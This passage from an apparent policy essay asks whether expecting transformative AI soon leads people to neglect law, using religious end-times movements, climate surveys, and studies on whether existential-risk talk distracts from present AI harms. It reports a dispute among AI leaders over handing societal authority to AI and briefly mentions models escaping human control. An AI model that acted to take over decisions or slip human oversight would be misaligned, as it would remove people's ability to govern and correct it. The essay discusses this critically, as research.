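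Postponing technical work also has drawbacks. Regulators need methods for testing models before they can require the tests. Researchers learn by doing research, and their findings take time to reach the companies that might use them. Someone who saves their effort for the period just before AI becomes dangerous may also misjudge when to begin. The calculation is a good reason to put off work that is mostly writing code and to begin consultations early, but a much weaker reason to move people from technical safety research to law.

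### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should let AI make important decisions for them. OpenAI executive Dean Ball had raised the subject at Harvard in October, when he said that many people in the industry expected machines to replace humans as the driving force in society because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay based on the lecture, gives the example of a company whose AI does almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow it down, competition will push them to step aside.

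Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

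Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake, though he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

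Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints his reply, in which he said that defenders of autocracy had always promised faster and better decisions. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, and that the same applied to government by AI. He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wanted limits where AI built its own successors and thought some uses might need to slow down to protect jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

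The people in this dispute disagreed about delegating decisions to AI, which is different from postponing reform. A legislature could delegate without postponing by passing a law this year that let AI decide benefit claims, with a right of appeal to a person. It could also postpone without delegating, by waiting until 2030, asking AI to draft a new benefits law, and then debating and voting on the draft itself. Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, argues that AI can't decide how a democracy should balance surveillance against liberty. That is an objection to delegating the choice, but people could still wait a few years and make the choice themselves with AI's help.

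Amodei rejects government by AI but has been willing to postpone some public control over AI. In a February interview with Patel, he suggested that representative governments might have a say in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes both remarks, objects that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. The public might then get its say only after a few companies had made the most important choices. Amodei does, however, want Congress to act now on testing and waiting periods.

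None of the leaders in the dispute said that lawmakers should stop work because AI would later do it for them, so the episode is weak evidence that short timelines lead to deferral. But postponing a reform can leave decisions to AI without anyone having voted for that. If competition pushes companies and agencies to take people out of their decisions before 2030, AI may already be making the choices the legislature had planned to return to.

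## What have people who expected the end of the present order done about its laws?

Religious and political groups have often believed that the present order was about to end while still living under its laws. Some ignored those laws, and some tried to overthrow them. The Jehovah's Witnesses challenged laws in the US Supreme Court and won. These cases can't show how people with short AI timelines behave, but they help identify which parts of such a belief draw people away from reform. The best recent survey suggests that expecting the end soon is not one of them.

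### Rules for a short wait

Many liberal theologians of the nineteenth century saw Jesus as chiefly a moral teacher. Albrecht Ritschl, for example, thought that people would build the kingdom of God themselves by doing God's will. In the 1890s the German scholar Johannes Weiss argued instead that Jesus expected God to bring the kingdom suddenly and very soon, and called on people to repent so that they would be ready. In the following decade Albert Schweitzer went further, arguing that when Jesus sent the twelve disciples out to preach, he expected the end to begin before they got back.

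Schweitzer called the moral teaching that went with this belief an interim ethic, a code of conduct meant only for the short time before the end. Stephen Witmer, a pastor and New Testament scholar, describes it in *Keeping Eschatology and Ethics Together*. People were to repent, which for Schweitzer included becoming better as well as regretting past sins. They were to serve others and accept suffering now so that they could reign in the kingdom later. The kingdom would be beyond good and evil and would need no moral rules. Schweitzer's Jesus saw no practical point in working out when people should obey the State, because the State would soon be gone.

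This is the most extreme case of the expected-value formula. S(L), the chance that the world lasts long enough for a slow reform, is zero. The share of its value that a late reform keeps, r, is also zero, because the kingdom has no courts. A fairer Roman law of debt would therefore have had an expected value of zero, however good it was.

In chapter 7 of his first letter to the Corinthians, from the 50s AD, Paul advises people to stay as they are. The married should not seek a divorce, and the unmarried would do better to remain single. Paul explains that the time is short and the world in its present form is passing away, so people who buy things should live as if they owned nothing. Biblical Archaeology Society's *Thinking About the Second Coming* cites the passage as a case where Paul's beliefs about the end shaped his advice. Paul also tells slaves not to let their condition trouble them,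 though the Greek leaves it unclear whether a slave who could go free should do so.

Paul doesn't suggest that anyone should try to change the law of slavery. The short time he expected may not be the whole explanation, because a few small congregations could not have changed Roman law even if they had expected Rome to last for ever. But he didn't neglect institutions altogether. In the previous chapter he tells the Corinthians to stop suing each other before pagan judges and to use private arbitration instead, which they could start the same week. He argues that since believers will one day judge the world, they should be able to find someone among themselves who can settle a dispute about money.

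Scholars disagree about whether Jesus taught an interim ethic, meant only for a brief wait before the kingdom came. *The Relationship Between Eschatology and Ethics in the Synoptic Gospels* (Capps, 1982) groups them partly by whether they think Jesus saw the kingdom as present or future. If it had already begun, his teaching described how to live in it. Witmer takes a middle position, in which the last days have started but are not complete. The Gospels also support many commands with reasons that don't depend on when the end comes. In the Sermon on the Mount, for example, Jesus tells people to love their enemies because God sends sun and rain to good and bad alike.

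Schweitzer thought that Jesus had been wrong about the end, but he still wanted modern people to live by the teaching, and claimed that it contained an "eternal inward truth" that did not depend on history. Witmer's main objection is that this separates the teaching from the expectation that Schweitzer had just used to explain it. Schweitzer could reply that a rule adopted for an emergency can also be a good rule in ordinary times, as Clark's "no regret" policies for AI are supposed to be. This dispute is about Jesus, and Paul's letter to Corinth is the safer example because Paul explicitly gives the shortness of the time as a reason for his advice.

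### Pessimism and social reform in America

In the early nineteenth century, most American Protestants who thought about the end times were postmillennialists. They believed that Christ would return after a thousand years of peace, which Christians would help bring about by improving society. Many of them campaigned against slavery and alcohol. Premillennialists believe that Christ will return first, after conditions on earth have become much worse. According to Christianity Today (2023), Americans lost faith in postmillennialism after the Civil War and lost more of it after the First World War, and premillennialism became the default among evangelicals.

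In an interview quoted in Christian Today's *Apocalypse Soon*, the historian Matthew Avery Sutton said that the theology of the 1880s and 1890s made radical evangelicals suspicious of government, because it taught them to expect every nation to surrender its power to a totalitarian ruler, the Antichrist. This suspicion has little to do with how long institutions take to build. If you think a tyrant is about to take over the state, a stronger state is dangerous even if you could build it by next week. Ball's fear that AI rules might help to concentrate power is a similar, secular worry, and it too would apply whatever the date.

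It is harder to show that the theology shaped the politics. A writer in Christianity Today (2026) had long argued that premillennial pessimism deadens concern for any social action except saving souls. The writer still believes this, but now wonders whether politics in today's America shapes beliefs about the end more than those beliefs shape politics. The sociologist Samuel Perry had expected right-wing Christians to move towards postmillennialism, because a hopeful theology gives a better reason to take over a country's institutions. But Perry told the magazine in 2023 that most of the Christian nationalists in the research still held the pessimistic view, and that it didn't motivate their political goals.

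The same could happen with AI. Engineers who have always disliked regulation may find it convenient to say that laws will arrive too late, and would have found another objection if AGI were fifty years away. To detect this, a researcher would need to know what these engineers thought about regulation before they formed a view about AGI.

### The Second Coming and climate policy

*End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, by the political scientists Barker and Bearce (2013), is the best-known attempt to measure how such beliefs affect support for a law. It used a 2007 national survey in which Americans rated, on a four-point scale, how strongly they agreed that global warming required immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and a catastrophic loss of life in future generations. Respondents also said whether they believed that Jesus would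 return to Earth someday, and about 56% did, including about three quarters of Republicans.

HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that believers in the Second Coming were over 12 percentage points less likely than others to agree strongly that the government should act on climate change, and over 10 points more likely to disagree. These figures control for demographic differences, political ideology, belief in the authority of the Bible and scepticism about climate change. The gap was wider without the controls for party, ideology and distrust of the media, according to Nature World News (2013). Controlling for party hides part of the belief's effect if the belief leads people to become Republicans, but leaving party out exaggerates the effect if Republicans pick up the belief from one another.

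Barker and Bearce's explanation is close to the lead-time argument about AI. People who expect less of a future give it less weight, so those with a short "shadow of the future" resist policies that cost money now but bring benefits much later. For example, they have less reason to support a carbon tax if they expect the world to end before the seas rise. Barker and Bearce also thought that a minority with this belief could block legislation, because the US Senate and the Electoral College give minorities so much power.

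Because the survey question uses the word "someday", a person who expects Jesus to return in ten thousand years would answer yes. The writer Joe Carter pointed out in *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* (2013) that the Second Coming has been in the Nicene Creed since 381, so almost every orthodox Christian in history would count as an end-times believer. The AI argument depends on whether people expect the end soon, which the survey didn't measure.

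Robin Veldman, who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about the climate and the end times, found more problems. *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, published in Religion Dispatches, explains that the climate question contained four claims: that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, that it should do so immediately, and that the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. People could reject any one of these. Veldman's interviewees distrusted government, which they blamed for taking prayer out of schools. In all nine focus groups, people also thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and they resented this because they believed the Bible was the only authority on how the world would end.

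Veldman met people who had given up on the climate because of the end times. At a small-town Pentecostal church, the pastor listed signs that the last days had come, from persecution abroad to a coming war with Iran. A woman in the focus group there said she didn't want polar bears to die, but that their loss was part of the world ending as it was supposed to and that money spent on research was wasted. By contrast, people who expected Jesus to return but didn't think they were living in the last days almost always mentioned a duty to look after the environment. Most of Veldman's interviewees rejected the idea that the end times excused inaction, and they had bank accounts and were sending their children to college.

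Veldman saw little environmental effort beyond recycling and admits that some of this was talk. The contrast still offers some support for crowding out, since apathy appeared where people felt the end was close. But it comes from only a few churches, and the Pentecostal group also believed that God had arranged the whole thing, so the interviews can't show which belief caused the apathy.

Other researchers have found religion less important than the 12-point gap suggests. The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that party affiliation was the main driver of American opinion on climate. Djupe and Burge (2023), in *Divine Attribution?*, reanalysed an earlier national survey and concluded that previous findings about religion were "not wrong, but overstated", because the effects depended on what people believed about secular matters. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations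 of religiosity* reviews the research on end-times belief and climate attitudes and calls the evidence mixed.

### A near end or one in God's hands

People can believe that the end is near without believing that God controls it, or the reverse. Two groups of researchers have tried to distinguish between these beliefs.

Kane and Perry (2024), in *Belief in divine (versus human) control of earth affects perceived threat*, found in a survey of more than 5,300 Americans that people who thought God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less worried about climate change. They then ran an experiment with over 3,300 other people. Some read an invented article reporting a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Others read a nearly identical article that reversed the roles, and a control group read nothing. Those who read that God was in control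 were less likely than those who read that humans were in control to call climate change a major problem, to want new policies, or to ask for information from the government's climate scientists.

Readers were assigned articles at random, so their politics can't explain the difference. The articles changed beliefs about who is in charge without needing to mention a date. In their summary, *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, Kane and Perry say the message about human control had the stronger influence of the two. So the experiment is stronger evidence that people become more willing to act when told the future is in human hands than that they lose interest when told it isn't.

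The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, using a questionnaire they had developed in six pilot studies. The respondents included Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They were asked how close the end of the world was, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine force would, how much influence they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime.

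Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war or technological risks like unregulated AI. They rated how serious it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget on the problem (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

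People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, while those who thought a divine force would bring the end were less willing. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* adds that people who felt they had some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions. The patterns remained after Billet's team allowed for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as you would expect, but the team was puzzled that they also supported more extreme action.

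Barker and Bearce's result may reflect belief in a divine plan rather than belief in an end. Their question about the Second Coming measured both, and in Billet's data belief in a divine plan is the one associated with inaction. Veldman's Pentecostals also held both beliefs, so their apathy is consistent with this explanation.

Billet's survey still can't show that expecting the end makes people want action. Anxious people might both expect the end and favour drastic measures, although the team did control for neuroticism. "In my lifetime" can also mean forty years, which would be a long timeline for AI. And imposing martial law is very different from drafting technical standards. The survey's lesson for AI, if it has one, is that a near date makes people want governments to do something big and fast. The team did not ask participants whether they would fund slower work, such as a ten-year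 programme to train judges.

### Believers who changed the law, and some who didn't

Stefan Skrimshire, a theologian at the University of Leeds, thinks people who expect a new order have an undeserved reputation for fanaticism or passivity. In *Activism for End Times* (2019), he distinguishes millennialism, the belief in a coming age of peace, from millenarianism, which expects that age to come within history and through political struggle. Millenarians can't be indifferent to politics on this account, but that is partly true by definition, because he puts believers who merely watch events unfold in another category. His examples are still useful because they show how differently people can act on the same hope.

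Thomas Müntzer helped lead the German peasants' uprising of 1525, which ended in a massacre and his execution. The historian Norman Cohn made him the central figure in a line of violent fanatics that extended to the Nazis and Stalin. Skrimshire prefers Gerrard Winstanley, whose Diggers occupied common land near London in 1649, after the English Civil War. The Diggers were pacifists who wanted the earth to be "a common treasury for all" and saw their farm as the start of the age promised in the Book of Revelation. Local landowners drove them out within about a year. Neither man left any laws, though later activists have borrowed from both.

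Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement founded in 2018, is a secular case. Its members believed it might already be too late to prevent some disasters, and critics called it a millenarian cult. Its members still thought government action was worthwhile, and demanded that governments tell the truth about the climate, cut emissions far faster and create a new institution, a citizens' assembly. In 2019 the British Parliament acknowledged a climate emergency, and the country committed itself to net zero emissions by 2050, a date Extinction Rebellion thought much too late. School strikes and other protests were also under way, so the movement can't take all the credit for these changes.

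People who are sure there is no time may damage legal institutions by bypassing them, which is a different harm from leaving them underfunded. The climate scholar Mike Hulme warned that talk of a climate emergency comes close to the language states use when they suspend civil liberties. Skrimshire finds Carl Schmitt's new popularity among environmental thinkers worrying. Schmitt, a leading jurist in Nazi Germany, despised parliaments for debating endlessly and thought that in an emergency the sovereign must step outside normal law and decide.

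Jehovah's Witnesses expect God to sweep away human governments and create a paradise on earth, and they don't vote or run for office. Yet in the 1930s and 1940s they brought a long series of cases to the US Supreme Court. In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), which arose from the arrest of Witnesses for preaching in the street, the Court held that the states had to respect the free exercise of religion, as the federal government already did. A few weeks later it allowed a school to expel Witness children who refused to salute the flag. The Witnesses kept litigating, and in 1943, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court reversed itself and ruled that no public school could force a pupil to salute.

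Jehovah's Witnesses wanted to preach to as many people as possible before the end, and police officers and school boards were in the way. They had no interest in improving the Constitution for the long run, but the rulings they won still protect Americans of every religion and none. The Supreme Court took three years to make the decisive reversal.

Something similar could happen with AI. Researchers who think they have three years to warn the public need legal protection to speak now, and might go to court or lobby for it without thinking about 2050. If anyone supported the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53 for that reason, the clauses would still be law after the three years had passed. But people who expect the end soon build only the institutions they happen to need. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, did a great deal for free speech but little for pensions.

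### Scholars who call AI expectation apocalyptic

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the apocalypses, God is about to defeat evil and give the faithful perfect bodies in a new kingdom. The books predict that technology will soon let people leave their bodies, copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. Even the dead may return as simulations. Both kinds of writing present the change as certain and good.

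Geraci writes about the hope that progress must lead to paradise. People who believe this have little reason to write laws, since regulation could only get in the way. By contrast, most people with short timelines who want treaties and compulsory tests expect AI to lead to disaster if nobody intervenes.

In *Conjuring the End*, an essay from January 2025, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that those who want to speed AI up and those who fear extinction are two sides of the same coin. Both say that enormously powerful AI is coming, have rich backers, and benefit when people believe them. Schwarz argues that the claim of inevitability, repeated often enough, raises the value of AI companies and stops people from imagining other futures. This suspicion is reasonable about a company that sells AI, but not about MIRI.

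*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) comes closest to a claim about crowding out. It compares statements by AI leaders and commentators, including Sam Altman, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with the speech of the Hebrew prophets. It borrows a distinction between "strong" stories about AI, which concern extinction or salvation, and "weak" ones, which concern matters such as policies for trustworthy AI. It argues that in a time of crisis the strong stories eclipse every alternative.

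That may be right, but their method is close reading, which can't show that anyone stopped working on policy. Some of the parallels are also weak. One is Altman's habit of saying what "we'll see in the coming years", which they concede sounds commonplace, though they think it matters that Altman is the one saying it. A forecast that sounds like Jeremiah's prophecies can still be correct, and it can lead its author to draft legislation.

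The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has often heard the comparison as an insult. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he says he thinks there is a real risk that AI wipes out humanity by the early 2030s, and complains that critics hear this as a prophecy that everyone will die. Saying that something might happen is different from saying that it will, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

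Häggström describes three ways to avoid the disaster. AI progress might hit a technical obstacle, alignment might prove much easier than expected, or people might halt the race until someone can show that continuing is safe. The third is "up to us", and Häggström is impatient with people who call it impossible, because their fatalism could be self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks this way has a strong reason to work on law.

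### What carries over to AI

Nobody working on AI seems to describe their own plans as an interim ethic, so the comparison is only an analogy. But the two share the reasoning that if the present order has only a few years left, people should drop work that needs longer. That reasoning applies less well to AI if people can change the outcome, if the date is uncertain, and if institutions may survive the event.

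Human control is the most important of these, judging by Billet's survey and by Kane and Perry's experiment. Most people who fear advanced AI think that governments or companies could prevent the worst. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But religion is less fatalistic than the comparison assumes. Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that a biblical prophet was a reason for hope, because the warning meant that there might still be time. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells Nineveh that it has forty days left. The king immediately decrees that everyone must fast and give up violence, and God spares the city. Schweitzer's Jesus also thought that people could hasten the kingdom by reforming themselves.

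People in AI are sometimes quite fatalistic. Ball described a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over from people, which puts the future almost as far outside human control as a divine plan does. If the religious evidence carries over at all, people who hold that view are likely to neglect law, even if they expect the change to take thirty years. People who expect AI in 2028 but think a treaty could stop it are likely to work on law. A survey to test this would have to ask both when people expect AI to arrive and whether they think anyone can change the outcome.

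In the formula, the payoff a slow project needs depends on how certain the forecast is. Under the early forecast used before, which left a 10% chance of six more years, a slow project needed seven times the payoff of a fast one if late work was worth nothing. If that chance fell to 1%, it would need 70 times the payoff. For someone certain that there won't be six more years, no payoff would be large enough. Even Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast was far from that certain.

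Believers can be uncertain too. Paul told another church that the day would come like a thief in the night, and Veldman's interviewees saved for college because they didn't know when Jesus would return. Meanwhile, some people in AI who would give a careful probability distribution still treat its median as a deadline.

The two cases differ more clearly in whether institutions survive. Law would be unnecessary in Schweitzer's kingdom. After transformative AI there may well be courts, elections and property, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever is in charge at the time could shape them for very long afterwards. In that case r is well above zero, and neglecting institutions would do serious harm. The exception is extinction, which would leave no institutions to reform. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone unless a law stops it should value that one law enormously and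 most others hardly at all. That position is about as close to an interim ethic as a secular view can be.

Rules made for a short wait can also last much longer than the wait they were meant for. Paul expected the world to pass away soon when he told slaves, in a letter, not to worry about their condition. Eighteen centuries later, American slaveholders were still quoting his letters to defend slavery. An emergency AI law with no expiry date might likewise still be in force in 2060, after people had forgotten the forecast behind it.

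## Does concern about future AI draw attention away from rules for present AI?

Critics say that talk of imminent AGI draws legislators, reporters and researchers towards future risks while existing systems do harm that ordinary law could prevent. Even a legislator with no opinion about when AGI will arrive can be influenced by people who have one. For example, a state committee with time for only one serious AI bill this year might spend it debating models that could escape human control instead of stopping employers from screening applicants with biased software.

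The complaint spread in 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks from AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, short timelines could crowd out legal work even if everyone who believed in them worked on law, because rules for future systems would take the place of rules for present ones.

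### How the distraction is supposed to work

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, argues in a position paper that concern about future AI draws attention away from rules for present AI. The paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), first criticizes the belief that AGI is inevitable. It argues that people who hold this belief think policy has to work around AGI's arrival, when policy could promote or prevent it. It says they then ask how to align AGI with human values, and stop asking which systems society wants and who should build them.

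If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future generations, the result outweighs any violation of living people's rights. Putting extinction risk first looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, so politicians can do it without arguing about who gains and who loses from AI today. Companies can accept it too, since it doesn't threaten their current business.

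The arithmetic comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and it doesn't depend on AI becoming dangerous soon. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 can therefore prioritize it without counting any future generations. The belief in inevitability also fits some people with short timelines much better than others. It fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI wants governments to stop AGI from being built.

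Loi and colleagues cite as evidence of influence a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later led the Senate's forums on AI with three other senators. The placement gave the funder's network access to an important office, but we can't tell from it whether Heinrich neglected any bill as a result.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that "deep hype" lasts longer than ordinary hype because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check that promise now, so companies can keep attracting attention and money from investors. They fill the gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from science and engineering. This makes democratic regulation look obsolete and private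 companies look like the rightful guardians of the future.

This works best when the date is vague. A forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 will be clearly wrong if none have appeared by January 2028. Forecasters can move their dates, so an early date restrains hype only if people keep track of missed forecasts. The paper is also theoretical. It analyses statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't measure how legislators responded.

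In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach concludes that present harms were sidelined, but mainly by promised benefits, such as cures for cancer, and by the belief that nobody could stop AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet didn't expect a pause. On this account, hope for AI's benefits distracted the senators more than fear of AI did. They still paid some attention to present problems, since one of the six hearings was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes.

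In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. They ask whether each alleged effect is real, whether such talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from current harms. They argue, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment than talk of existential risk, which critics blame, and that it also explains the worry about existential risk. They accept that some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

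### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024, on whether reading about AI's existential risks draws public attention away from its immediate ones. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

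Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The P values are adjusted for the large number of tests. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
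| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
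| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that concern about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study found no such drop, with a larger sample and with each person rating every type of outcome instead of one chosen at random. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

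This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants rated each concern separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose which to address. The first two studies did include ranking questions, which force a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in funding or regulators' attention.

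The headlines were also about extinction rather than when AGI would arrive, and a reader can fear extinction while assuming it is a problem for 2100. To test the effect of short timelines, researchers could describe the same danger to two groups, dating it to 2028 for one and 2060 for the other, and ask each to divide ten committee hearings among a list of AI bills.

Psychologists call the idea behind this charge the "finite pool of worry". In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate, which participants still considered a bigger threat than COVID-19. If a pandemic that closed schools and offices didn't displace that concern, talk of AGI probably won't displace concern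 about present AI. But this too is a finding about worry rather than legislation, and a parliament can postpone a climate bill that its voters still care about.

### Researchers and reporters

People who study AI's dangers mostly belong to one of two fields. AI safety focuses on the risk of losing control of very capable systems, and AI ethics on harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both.

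Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics. The links between the fields depended on few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers.

The gap may be narrower than these figures suggest. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure rather than from a division between the fields. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network counted as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields.

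To show that safety research displaces ethics research, researchers would need to find ethics losing staff, grants or conference places because safety gained them. Even complete separation between the fields wouldn't show this, since two fields can rarely collaborate without competing for resources. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of tension between the fields but don't try to settle it. Their keywords also can't identify who expects advanced AI soon, since a paper on making a model robust counts as safety work whatever its authors' timelines.

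They do give a reason to worry about the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They say that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't engage with long-term catastrophic risks. A government that listens to only one field may leave out rules it needs for the risks the other field studies.

The press doesn't seem preoccupied with rogue AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with the research papers in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Journalists put more emphasis on tangible social harms, including misinformation and malicious uses of AI, while researchers often focused on technical failures. Journalists might have covered those social harms even more without talk of AGI, but they were still covering them.

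### Is attention a fixed pool?

The charge that concern about future AI distracts from present AI assumes that attention given to one risk must come from another. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that alarm about AI safety could make people pay more attention to AI as a whole, and some of that attention could reach AI ethics. Both can happen. If a committee can hold only ten hearings, each one on future AI leaves one fewer for other subjects, including present AI. But a newspaper that hires a second AI reporter after an alarming open letter can cover both subjects more.

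Häggström cites some early evidence that total attention to AI issues can grow, so concern about safety need not reduce attention to ethics. Attention and resources for AI ethics seem to have increased substantially in the months after the 2023 letters, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain much of the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mostly with safety, says none of this evidence is conclusive.

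Häggström also objects to calling the dangers of advanced AI "long-term". The label made more sense before forecasts shortened, and by 2024 Häggström found it confusing for something that many leading experts expected this decade. A law that takes six years to apply can easily be further off. But the objection doesn't show how likely the danger is, which matters more than the label. Any time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted, but if the danger is real, legislators may be right to give it some of the time they would have spent on other AI bills.

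In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends studying harms before they happen. He thinks this is worthwhile when technology is advancing fast, companies can deploy it soon after inventing it, the outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. Lazar says researchers should stay within a "technological horizon", the range of futures they can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, they should look for particular hazards, such as AI agents giving the companies that run big online platforms even more power, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

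Lazar's best example comes from the critics' own field, where much of what people now call present harm was predicted before it happened. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits their warnings with reducing the damage.

Lazar thinks transformative AI is probably near enough to study, because there is a real chance of it within a decade. If it arrives that soon, it will probably resemble current systems, come from existing companies and enter a society much like today's. An early date therefore makes it easier to study and to write rules for. If it came in 2060, Lazar's method would have much less information to draw on.

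Lazar calls the distraction complaint "wrong on every level", but also says that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question. If so, the complaint might be right in some places, and a legislature is the obvious place to look.

### What legislators have worked on

No published study seems to test directly whether talk of AGI displaces present harms from a legislature's agenda. The closest evidence shows what legislators paid attention to, but not what they would have done without the talk of AGI.

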